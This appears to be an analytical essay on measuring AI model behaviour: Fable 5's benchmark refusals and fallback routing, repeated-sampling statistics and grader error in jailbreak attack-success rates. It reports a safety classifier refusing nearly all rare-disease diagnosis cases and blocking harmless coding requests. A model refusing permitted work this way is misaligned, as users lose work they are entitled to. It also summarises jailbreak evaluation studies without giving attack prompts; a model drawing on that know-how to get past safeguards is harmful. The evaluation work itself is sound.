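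In RareBench, a model must give ten likely diagnoses for a list of symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and one further reply was unreadable, which left six to score. Okonkwo and colleagues report that the first diagnosis was correct in 0.36% of cases and say they computed this from six responses. But 0.36% is 4 out of 1,122, which counts the refusals and the unreadable reply as failures. Four out of six is 67%, with a Wilson interval from 30% to 90%. Neither figure is a good measure of how well Fable 5 diagnoses rare diseases.

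When Okonkwo and colleagues sent the 1,115 refused cases again with a more neutral prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 and put the right diagnosis first in 39.4% of them. The other models had done so in 20.9% to 27.7% of the full set. But the 104 cases were far from typical. In one source collection, made up largely of severe childhood metabolic disorders, Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of 624 cases. In another, where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, it refused 48.8% of 82. (The study attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they add up to the 1,011 refusals in the rerun.) The smaller collection therefore supplied about 40% of the answered cases but only 7% of those sent. The researchers rightly warn against treating the 39.4% as a score for the whole test.

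They also checked for a hidden fallback to another model, because Anthropic's release documents described blocked requests as going to Opus 4.8. The API named Fable 5 as the model in all 1,945 refused responses, which they took as evidence that the safeguard was not working as documented.

A simpler explanation is that the API used a fallback only for customers who had set one up, and otherwise returned refusals under the name of the requested model. Anthropic's documentation from June 2026 confirms this behavior. The explanation is also consistent with the 39 refusals on MedXpertQA Text that contained some clinical reasoning, since the classifier could have stopped those replies partway through.

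The check couldn't have detected a working fallback. If Opus 4.8 had taken over and answered, the response would have counted as an answer, so its name would have appeared among the answered questions. The RareBench results are better evidence that no fallback was running. Opus 4.8 refused none of the 1,122 cases when asked directly, so with a fallback running, it would have answered nearly all the cases that Fable 5 refused.

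The study therefore measured Fable 5 as a customer would find it through the API without a fallback, and its failure scores fairly describe that service. None of this explains why the classifier blocked routine medical questions.

### Measuring the model or the product

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes a "pure" evaluation, meant to measure Fable 5 without any influence from Opus 4.8, from a "practical" one that includes refusals and fallbacks. Testers disagree about which kind of score to publish.

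People who study AI risks or progress have good reason to want the model's own score, because filters can fail and developers can change them at any time, while the underlying ability remains. Mercor, a company that runs tests of professional work, recorded a change in a product score after a filter changed. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and restored it in July, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new version had an additional cybersecurity classifier, which blocked more harmless coding requests. The score on Mercor's software test fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on a separate test of office work stayed at about 43%. Mercor attributes the fall to the classifier, and the pattern supports that, though a count of fallbacks would be better evidence. Anyone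 using these scores to track AI progress would have recorded a decline in ability that probably didn't happen.

The best argument for the product score is that customers can't buy the model without its filters. A programmer who used Fable 5 for debugging got worse results in July than in June, and only a product score shows this. Tests of agents already measure more than the model. Sun and colleagues define the agent they test as a model together with its harness, and a filter is one more component that affects the result.

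Each score is right for its own purpose, but both are harder to obtain than their supporters suggest. Excluding refused tasks does not give a true model score, for the reasons above. The cleanest comparison is between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. R&D World (2026), using figures from Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the two models, gives 88.0% for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 84.3% for Fable 5, and attributes the gap to switches to Opus 4.8 during tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, both score 85.0%. But Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers couldn't repeat the measurement. Independent testers also use different set-ups from Anthropic's. Vals AI measured Fable 5 with fallback at 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about 3.8 points below Anthropic's figure, which is close to the 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

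A product score is hard to define for Fable 5 because it was several products. Claude Code switched models automatically, the plain API refused, and the API with a fallback answered. In June, Anthropic's automatic server-side fallback was also unavailable for bulk jobs and on other companies' cloud platforms. The GPQA Diamond score differs by 37.6 points between the API with a fallback and the API without one. The product also changed after launch in ways unrelated to the July return. Anthropic replaced the initial safeguard on AI-development requests with one that triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and revised its system card to reflect the change.

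A tester can report both the fallback score and the failure score instead of choosing one. With those scores and the number of refused tasks, a reader can calculate everything in the Fable 5.1 table, including the limits on the model's own ability.

### How leaderboards label fallback results

Leaderboards don't yet follow a common practice. Artificial Analysis includes the fallback label in the model's name. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a later article in The Batch, lists Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index as "max reasoning with fallback". At launch, Artificial Analysis also named Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Naming the fallback model is useful because Anthropic now offers a default setting that chooses it by type of refusal, and the recommended models can change. Some types have no recommended fallback, so a score "with fallback" can still include refusals that the tester had to count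 in some other way.

Vals AI shows the fallback score in its main table and explains it in a note further down the page. The table for Fable 5.1 lists SRE Bench at 22.90%, and only the note gives the 10.69% and the 195 tasks. Anyone who copies the number from the table will probably omit the explanation.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has columns for the model, effort setting and harness, but not for fallback to another model after a refusal. It lists a 43.4% pass rate for Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5's classifiers can decline requests, so readers can't tell from the table whether another model finished some of its tasks.

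UK AISI's Inspect can now record, for every task, which model the tester requested, which one answered and how many fallbacks occurred. One run can therefore supply both the fallback score and the failure score. The count includes fallbacks during grading, so if a Claude model is also the grader, a task may appear to have used a fallback when the tested model answered without one.

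## Failure in one attempt, in any attempt and in every attempt

A tester who makes several attempts at each request can combine the outcomes into three different rates. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts in which some event occurs, such as a harmful answer. The any-attempt rate is the share of requests on which the event occurs at least once, and the every-attempt rate is the share on which it occurs every time. Suppose a tester sends four harmful requests five times each, and the model gives 5, 2, 1 and 0 harmful answers. The per-attempt rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The any-attempt rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the every-attempt rate is 1 out of 4, or 25%.

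Capability testers have their own names for these rates. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model completes in at least one of k attempts. It suits programming tests, where automatic checks can pick out the attempt that worked, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual way of estimating it. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the share of tasks completed in all k attempts, because customer service requires consistency. Safety testers' ASR@N is the same measure as pass@k, except that it counts successful attacks instead of completed tasks, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the same formula for both.

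The shared formula can mislead because a high pass@k is desirable, while a high ASR@N is not. If ASR@10 is 30%, the model withheld harmful answers in all ten attempts on the other 70% of requests. A safeguard has to work every time, so that 70% is the safety counterpart of pass^k.

*E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools to make changes in software products, reports all three rates for three attempts per task. Kimi-K3, the best of 11 models, succeeded in 73.79% of attempts. It completed 87.62% of tasks at least once but only 58.82% all three times. An operator who saw only the 87.62% figure would overestimate the model's reliability, because it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 28.8% of tasks.

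### The formulas for one request

Let p be the elicitation probability, the chance that one attempt at a particular request produces the event. The chance that an attempt doesn't produce it is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of N attempts produces it is (1 − p)^N. In all other cases the event occurs at least once, so

chance of the event in any of N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

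chance of the event in every one of N attempts = p^N

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that completes a task 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing it 20 times in a row.

The formulas require p to stay the same, so the provider must not change the model or its filters between attempts. They also require that one outcome doesn't influence another. An attacker who learns from earlier refusals breaks this condition, and so does a server that sends a repeated conversation straight to a fallback model. The grader also has to label every outcome correctly. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a simpler mistake, in which testers run one program through n test cases and enter n in the formula as the number of attempts, even though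 the model made only one attempt when it wrote the program.

In practice the tester doesn't know p. Suppose the event occurs in c of n attempts, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The standard estimates for k attempts are

any-attempt estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

every-attempt estimate = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

The any-attempt estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include the event at least once. With 2 harmful answers in 10 attempts and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no harmful answer, so the estimate is 77.8%. Putting the observed 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67.2%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this shortcut is too low on average. The corresponding shortcut for the every-attempt rate, p^k, is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical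 Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

The number of attempts also limits what the tester can estimate. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of the any-attempt rate exists when k is larger than n, so estimating a rate for 1,000 attempts from 10 requires a further assumption about how p varies between requests. A count of zero can also mislead, because it makes both the estimate and its calculated standard error zero, even though a request with p = 5% will produce no events in ten attempts about 60% of the time.

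### Why the average is not enough

A tester can't work out the any-attempt rate from the average rate alone. For example, two systems could both fail in 1% of attempts on average. In system A, every request has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt. In system B, 1% of requests always fail and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | Any-attempt rate, system A | Any-attempt rate, system B |
|---|---|---|
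| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Repeating almost any request enough times will make system A fail, but repetition has no effect on whether system B fails. To reduce failures, developers of system B can look for what the failing requests have in common, but this won't help with system A because its failures have no common cause in the requests. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two systems. Two attempts per request start to reveal the difference, because a request that fails once in system B will certainly fail again, while in system A it has only a 1% chance of doing so.

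If the average rate per attempt is m, the any-attempt rate over N attempts lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^N, and the every-attempt rate lies between m^N and m. Both equal m when each request's probability p is either 0 or 1. When all requests have the same probability, the any-attempt rate is at its highest and the every-attempt rate is at its lowest. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N rises steeply at first and then flattens, so concentrating the same average on fewer requests lowers the any-attempt rate. Real systems fall between these extremes. If Kimi-K3 had the same 73.79% chance on every task in E-Bench, it would complete 98% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 40% every time. The actual rates of 88% and 59% show that some tasks are much harder for it than others.

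In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each of 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models 49 times at each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The per-attempt rate of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-attempt rate, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts, rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the models became less likely to give harmful answers to many of the requests. For other requests, the chance of a harmful answer rose from almost none to a small one, which was often enough to produce at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts.

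The choice of rate can also decide whether a new version of a model counts as an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version given further training, using 507 tasks from five kinds of business. The per-attempt success rate rose by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points, depending on the business. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The extra training seems to have enabled the model to complete few new tasks, but it made the model more consistent on tasks it could already complete occasionally, which is a gain for a customer who makes only one attempt.

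### Why repeated attempts are not fresh evidence

Repeated attempts at one request reveal little about other requests, as the earlier example of 20 refusals in 200 attempts showed. This is because the uncertainty in a per-attempt rate comes both from variation in outcomes between attempts at the same request and from variation in elicitation probabilities between requests.

For a request with probability p, the share of events observed in N attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Let w be the average of p(1 − p) over requests, and let b be the variance of p between requests. The observed share for a randomly chosen request then has a variance of b + w/N. Averaging over M independently chosen requests divides this by M, which gives the formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive:

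variance of the average rate = (b + w/N)/M

More attempts shrink only w/N, while more requests shrink both parts.

Suppose a tester sends 200 requests ten times each, and the elicitation probabilities follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. This one puts about 30% of requests below a probability of 1% and a few far above the average, which is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. Its variance is

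b = (0.4 × 4)/(4.4² × 5.4) = 0.0153

The total variance of a single attempt is 0.0909 × 0.9091, or 0.0826, so w is 0.0826 − 0.0153 = 0.0673. The standard error, the square root of the variance of the average, is therefore

√((0.0153 + 0.0673/10)/200) = 0.0105, or 1.05 percentage points

A tester who treated all 2,000 attempts as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.0826/2,000), or 0.64 points, and report a 95% interval of about 9.1% ± 1.3 points. The correct interval is about 9.1% ± 2.1 points, because two attempts at the same request have a correlation of b/0.0826, or 0.185. With that correlation, the 2,000 attempts give as precise an estimate as about 750 independent attempts would.

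The gap can be wider when requests differ more. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and made 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, while treating every attempt as independent gave 2.5 points. As they added attempts, the incorrect figure kept shrinking, but the correct one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

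The tester can easily avoid the mistake by calculating one rate per request, taking the standard deviation of those rates and dividing it by √M. This includes both sources of variation and doesn't require b or w. The tester also has to calculate the any-attempt rate for each request before averaging. In the Beta example, the true any-attempt rate for ten attempts is 41%, but putting the 9.1% average into the formula gives 61%.

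The standard error of 1.05 points applies when the 200 requests represent a larger population. If the tester cares only about those 200 requests, b drops out and the standard error is √(0.0673/2,000), or 0.58 points. A developer comparing two versions of a model on a fixed test set may reasonably use the smaller figure. But that figure doesn't support claims about other requests, and neither figure corrects for a test set that poorly represents what users ask.

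### Dividing a budget between requests and attempts

With a fixed total of T attempts, the number of requests is M = T/N and the variance becomes (Nb + w)/T. This is smallest when N is 1, so sending T different requests once each gives the most precise estimate of an average. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related measure, assuming new requests cost nothing. For 2,000 attempts in the Beta example, the options are as follows.

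| Requests | Attempts per request | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.64 points |
| 400 | 5 | 0.85 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.05 points |
| 100 | 20 | 1.37 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2.83 points |

New requests are rarely free, because somebody has to write and check them. If a new request costs R times as much as an attempt, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

N = √(R × w/b)

In the example w/b is 4.4, so if a request costs as much as 20 attempts, the tester should make about nine attempts at each request. The more the requests differ, the larger b is and the fewer repeats are worthwhile. Large differences seem to be common. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and attributes about 80% of the variance in the estimated score to differences between questions.

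An unbiased estimate of the any-attempt rate over ten attempts (ASR@10) needs at least ten attempts per request, however many requests there are. A tester who also wants the single-attempt rate could send a large set of requests once each and make repeated attempts at a random subset.

Even when the test set is fixed, the tester can choose how to distribute attempts among the requests. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes a few pilot attempts at every request, followed by more attempts at those whose outcomes vary. Each request's share of the total is proportional to its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so a request with p = 50% would get about five times as many attempts as one with p = 1%. This makes the average more precise but is risky in a safety test. If all the pilot attempts at a request end in refusal, its estimated standard deviation is zero and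 it gets no further attempts, even though such requests are the most likely to have rare failures.

Adaptive methods, which choose the next request based on earlier outcomes, can also leave requests untested. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), one such method had tried only 26% of the requests in a safety test after making as many attempts as there were requests. It needed up to four times as many attempts to try them all. Adaptive methods can still save many attempts when measuring capability. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 attempts on a programming test between new tasks and repeats. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

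### How often a single attempt misleads

In Larsen's experiment, a larger share of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 1 than at temperature 0 for all four models, but the size of the increase varied. The share rose from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B and from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

With only two labels, this flip rate equals the any-attempt rate minus the every-attempt rate, because the label changes when the event occurs in some attempts but not all. The flip rate therefore tends to grow with the number of attempts. Larsen's averages for the two temperatures, 7.8% and 19.4%, are comparable because both come from five attempts per request. The overall average of 24.9% isn't comparable with either because it comes from 20 attempts at mixed temperatures.

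Temperature also affects how often a single attempt differs from the majority label. When Larsen mixed temperatures, one attempt by Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority on about 7.5% of requests. At a fixed temperature, one attempt differed from the majority of five on 1.3% of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. These figures slightly understate the disagreement, because each attempt is part of the majority it is compared with. Larsen recommends at least three attempts when temperatures are mixed, which brings agreement to 95%, and ten for important decisions. However, three attempts are too few to find rare failures. If a model answers a harmful request one time in ten, there is only a 27% chance that it will do so in three attempts.

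The average can stay stable even when individual labels change between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated runs at temperature 0 changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal labels, but the changes nearly cancelled out, and the study's main summary measure moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight runs. This is expected in theory, because one attempt per request gives an unbiased estimate of the average even when it is misleading about individual requests.

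Based on 100 attempts at each combination of request and temperature, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) claims that tests with one to three attempts systematically underestimate the risk of failure. Such tests do underestimate the any-attempt rate. They also underestimate the failure rate of most individual requests that rarely fail, since three attempts will usually show no failures. But they don't systematically underestimate the average failure rate across requests, because overestimates for the few requests that happen to fail during the test offset underestimates for the many that don't.

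Large commercial models can also give varying replies at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. They report exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test compared the wording of replies and did not measure refusals.

### Counting only attacks that work every time

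Monteuuis and colleagues argue that the usual attack success rate is inflated because it counts attacks that succeed by luck. They propose counting an attack as successful only if a grader returns a "harmful" verdict in all k evaluations. They applied this rule to four attack methods, five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and two grader models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. The rate for one method fell from 96% to 80%.

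The repetition in this experiment was mostly in the grading. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the grader's temperature to 0, the rates for one verdict and ten verdicts were identical in every combination, and they concluded that the grader's randomness caused the whole decline. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how consistently an attack works when repeated against the same model. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts can also reject real successes, since a grader that recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

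The size of the effect is uncertain too. The paper describes its evaluation set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. It uses five seeds per prompt and calculates confidence intervals as if every prompt-seed pair were independent. For the reasons above, those intervals are probably too narrow.

An every-attempt rate is still the right measure for some purposes. An operator who relies on an agent to process refunds needs it to work every time, which is the case τ-bench was designed for. A developer testing whether a new safeguard stops a known attack needs examples that worked reliably before the change, because otherwise a later refusal could be luck. The rate also matters if an attacker gets only one chance, perhaps because the provider closes accounts after a failed attempt, since it shows what share of requests the attacker could count on. The attacker's average chance of success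 is still the per-attempt rate.

The every-attempt rate is the wrong measure of whether a safeguard protects against people who can try again. If a model has a 90% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, it has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so the every-attempt rule would usually count the request as safe. Monteuuis and colleagues acknowledge that the any-attempt rate suits an attacker who needs only one success. Their claim that single-attempt rates are biased upwards is therefore misleading, because a single-attempt rate may be a good estimate of the per-attempt rate, which is higher than the every-attempt rate.

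### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two attack success rates shows that one system is safer than another, or that one attack method is stronger.

1. An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests attackers make, what resources they have, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result.
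2. A claim that one system is safer than another is a claim about these underlying probabilities, and it extends beyond the requests in the test.
3. The two probabilities must therefore be comparable, and a difference between them must bear on the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence.
4. The measured rates must also be accurate estimates of those probabilities. The requests must represent the intended harms, and the grader must apply the intended definition of success. They call this measurement validity.

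They conclude that coherence and validity together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and they also call comparable probabilities necessary. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

Their main example of this error is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to choose the most promising and judged only that reply. For the older method, they judged a single reply to each request. The 89% is therefore close to an any-attempt rate for 392 attempts, while the 31% is a per-attempt rate. If every request had a 0.56% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts would be enough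 to reach 89%, so these figures don't establish whether the new method is better.

Another experiment suggests that repetition alone can greatly increase the success rate. Chu and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B once each and reported that 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The strongest of the 17 attack methods that Chu and colleagues tested reached 88%, also over about 50 attempts per request. The two teams used different graders, so the difference between 83% and 88% isn't reliable. But much of the attack's apparent gain, from 31% to 88%, could have come from the extra attempts.

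The same requests illustrate a failure of validity. Chu and colleagues presented ten of them as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless, so a high success rate on those ten requests is weak evidence of danger.

One could object that the coherence condition is too strict, because rates of different kinds can sometimes show which method is stronger. Suppose the results had been reversed, with 89% for a method allowed one attempt and 31% for a method allowed 392. Extra attempts can't lower an any-attempt rate, so the first method would be stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues could reply that the 31% is then an upper limit on the second method's single-attempt rate, so the comparison is between like quantities after all. That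 seems right, and it means that readers should check whether a difference in attempt budgets could explain the result before they dismiss a comparison.

The validity condition is harder to meet, because nobody knows exactly which requests future attackers will make and every grader makes mistakes. Requiring testers to eliminate these problems would rule out almost all comparisons. But Chouldechova and colleagues present validity as part of a sufficient condition, so an imperfect test can still be useful if its likely error is too small to explain the difference between systems. In one of their examples, two systems are equally vulnerable and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each. With a grader like that, a gap of 50 points would probably reflect a real difference, but a gap of 3 points would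 not be evidence of one.

Testers can also make a narrower claim, such as "System X answered more of these 500 requests than system Y", which describes the results and doesn't depend on how well the requests represent real attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the conditions also don't apply to tests that only try to find out whether a harmful behaviour is possible.

Rankings may hold even when the rates themselves are unreliable, which is another possible defence of looser comparisons. Monteuuis and colleagues found that their attack methods kept the same order whether they required one harmful verdict or ten. But rankings can also reverse. If 10% of requests to a system always fail and the rest never do, its failure rate after one attempt is ten times system A's. After 100 attempts, its any-attempt rate is still 10%, while system A's is 63%.

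It is therefore reasonable in practice to require conceptual coherence, which takes little extra work if testers keep the outcome of every attempt. With 392 recorded outcomes per request, anyone can calculate a per-attempt rate or an any-attempt rate for a smaller number of attempts. Outcomes that weren't recorded often can't be reconstructed later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

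## How grading mistakes grow with the number of attempts

An any-attempt rate counts a request as a failure if the grader flags any reply, so each extra attempt adds another chance for a grading mistake. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags a share f of its harmless replies. If these false positives occur independently, the grader will record a failure on 1 − (1 − f)^N of the requests after N attempts at each, the same formula that applies to real failures.

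| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With 100 attempts per request, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies makes a perfectly safe system appear to fail on 63% of requests. Keeping that figure below 1% requires a grader that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless reply in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a grader's error rate is that low, a tester would have to check about 30,000 harmless replies by hand and find no false positives.

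Most systems do fail sometimes. If p is the elicitation probability and t is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, the chance of a flag on one attempt is tp + f(1 − p), an expression that Chouldechova and colleagues use for single attempts. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) extends it to N repetitions, which gives

recorded any-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^N

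Grading mistakes make up a larger share of recorded failures when a system fails less often. Suppose a grader flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. If 5% of responses are real failures, about 83% of the flags are correct. If only 0.1% are real failures, about 8% of the flags are correct.

This may explain why two hand checks of flagged replies seem to disagree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a single flagged reply was weak evidence of a harmful answer, especially for an attack method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 flagged replies, and false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts. Most of the repeated runs contained several harmful replies, so one false positive rarely changed the result.

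Capability tests have the same problem, because a grader that accepts wrong answers inflates pass@k. For the three best graders in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

False negatives, the harmful replies that a grader misses, lower the recorded rate. Repetition reduces this effect when failures are common. If p is 5% and the grader misses one harmful reply in five, the recorded per-attempt rate is 4%, but the recorded any-attempt rate after 100 attempts is 98.3% instead of 99.4%. Repetition helps much less when failures are rare. If p is 0.1% with the same grader, the recorded any-attempt rate after 100 attempts is 7.7% instead of 9.5%, still about a fifth too low.

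### How often real graders are wrong

Safety testers mostly use three kinds of automatic grader: keyword matching, classifiers and model graders. Keyword matching searches a reply for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a successful attack. Model graders, such as the juries in the biology tests, are general language models that follow written instructions.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The table shows the results for keyword matching and three classifiers. The last column applies each grader's false-positive rate to a system that never fails.

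| Grader | Successes missed, of 48 | Other replies flagged, of 992 | False any-attempt rate at N = 100, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 (2.7%) | 94% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 (2.0%) | 87% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 (0.6%) | 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 (4.5%) | 99% |

None of the four graders is accurate enough to measure an any-attempt rate over 100 attempts without correction. A grader's total can also look plausible when most of its flags are wrong. OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6% of the replies, close to the researcher's 4.6%, but only 13 of its 58 flags were correct.

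Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of success. When a model answered a request for fake news with an obviously absurd story, keyword matching would count a success because the model had not refused, while the human guideline required that the story could cause harm. Only one person labelled the responses, so the count of 48 successes reflects one reasonable standard, and other people might have applied a different one. GPT-4o, used as a grader with explicit criteria and a yes-or-no verdict, matched the human labels most closely.

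### Shared blind spots

The last column of the table assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent across attempts, but many mistakes recur with the same kind of request. For example, OpenAI Moderation judges the reply without seeing the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It might flag nearly every refusal on such a topic and almost none on other topics.

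The false any-attempt rate grows more slowly when a grader's mistakes recur on the same requests. If a grader always flags harmless replies to 1% of requests and never flags harmless replies to the rest, the rate stays at 1% after any number of attempts. For an average false-positive rate of 1%, the 63% at N = 100 is therefore an upper limit, and the true figure lies between 1% and 63%.

When false negatives are dependent in the same way, repeating a query doesn't make the grader more likely to catch a failure. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to misinformation requests. A model could write a convincing fake news story on every one of 1,000 attempts without this grader recording a failure.

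Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four graders with 6,642 human labels. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other graders had mislabelled. If the graders' mistakes were independent, the two accuracies would have been roughly the same. For some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

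The paper's claim that graders perform little better than a coin flip is based only on replies that another automatic grader had already flagged, since people labelled no others. This excluded most of the plain refusals that any grader would get right, so the graders would probably be much more accurate across all the replies in an ordinary test.

### Three graders and 50 requests

An October 2026 study shows how far the choice of grader can move a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on three open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 harmful requests. They graded the results in three ways:

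- keyword matching, which counted a success if a reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases;
- a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies, which counted a success if its risk score was above 0.5;
- a model grader, Qwen3 30B, which scored whether a reply refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

| Test | Keywords | Classifier | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
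| All eight attack methods, three models | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| One class of inputs, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, one attempt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, 100 attempts | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The class of inputs in the second row ranked first of the eight methods under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the model grader. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only restated the request. Such replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone do harm.

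For another attack method, the classifier was stricter than the model grader, recording no successes in 150 cases while the model grader recorded 56. Keyword matching can also miss successes. With one method, the model grader counted all 50 requests to Vicuna as successes, but keyword matching counted only 46, presumably because some replies included a refusal phrase and then answered anyway.

In the repeated-request experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, with no attack applied, at a temperature of 0.8. The 100% score under keyword matching means only that every request produced at least one reply without a listed phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even a small chance of a reply without a listed phrase is enough to produce this score. If the chance were 5% per attempt, a request would have a 99.4%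 chance of producing at least one such reply in 100 attempts. Sending each of the 50 requests only once would still produce no such replies about one time in 13.

Manual inspection put the success rate at about 42%, or 21 of the 50 requests. One author made these judgements without a written standard, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the figure as informal. It is still much closer to the model grader's 50% than to the keyword score. Repetition also seems to have exposed real failures, since no request had succeeded on a single attempt under any grader. Chouldechova and colleagues recorded the 83% with the same model, over 50 attempts at a much higher temperature. Part of that figure may also be grading error, because higher temperatures produce more incoherent text.

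Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of attempts allowed for two attack methods against Vicuna, using the model grader throughout. Method A scored 32% with one reply per request, and method B scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When method A was given five replies per request and method B only one search of up to five rounds, A rose to 66% and B fell to 16%, so A went from trailing by 32 points to leading by 50.

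The new conditions reduced both the number of attempts allowed for method B and the number of starting points for its search, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts. Equal limits on replies also don't equalize the compute each method uses, because method B makes further calls to the model to revise and check its prompts.

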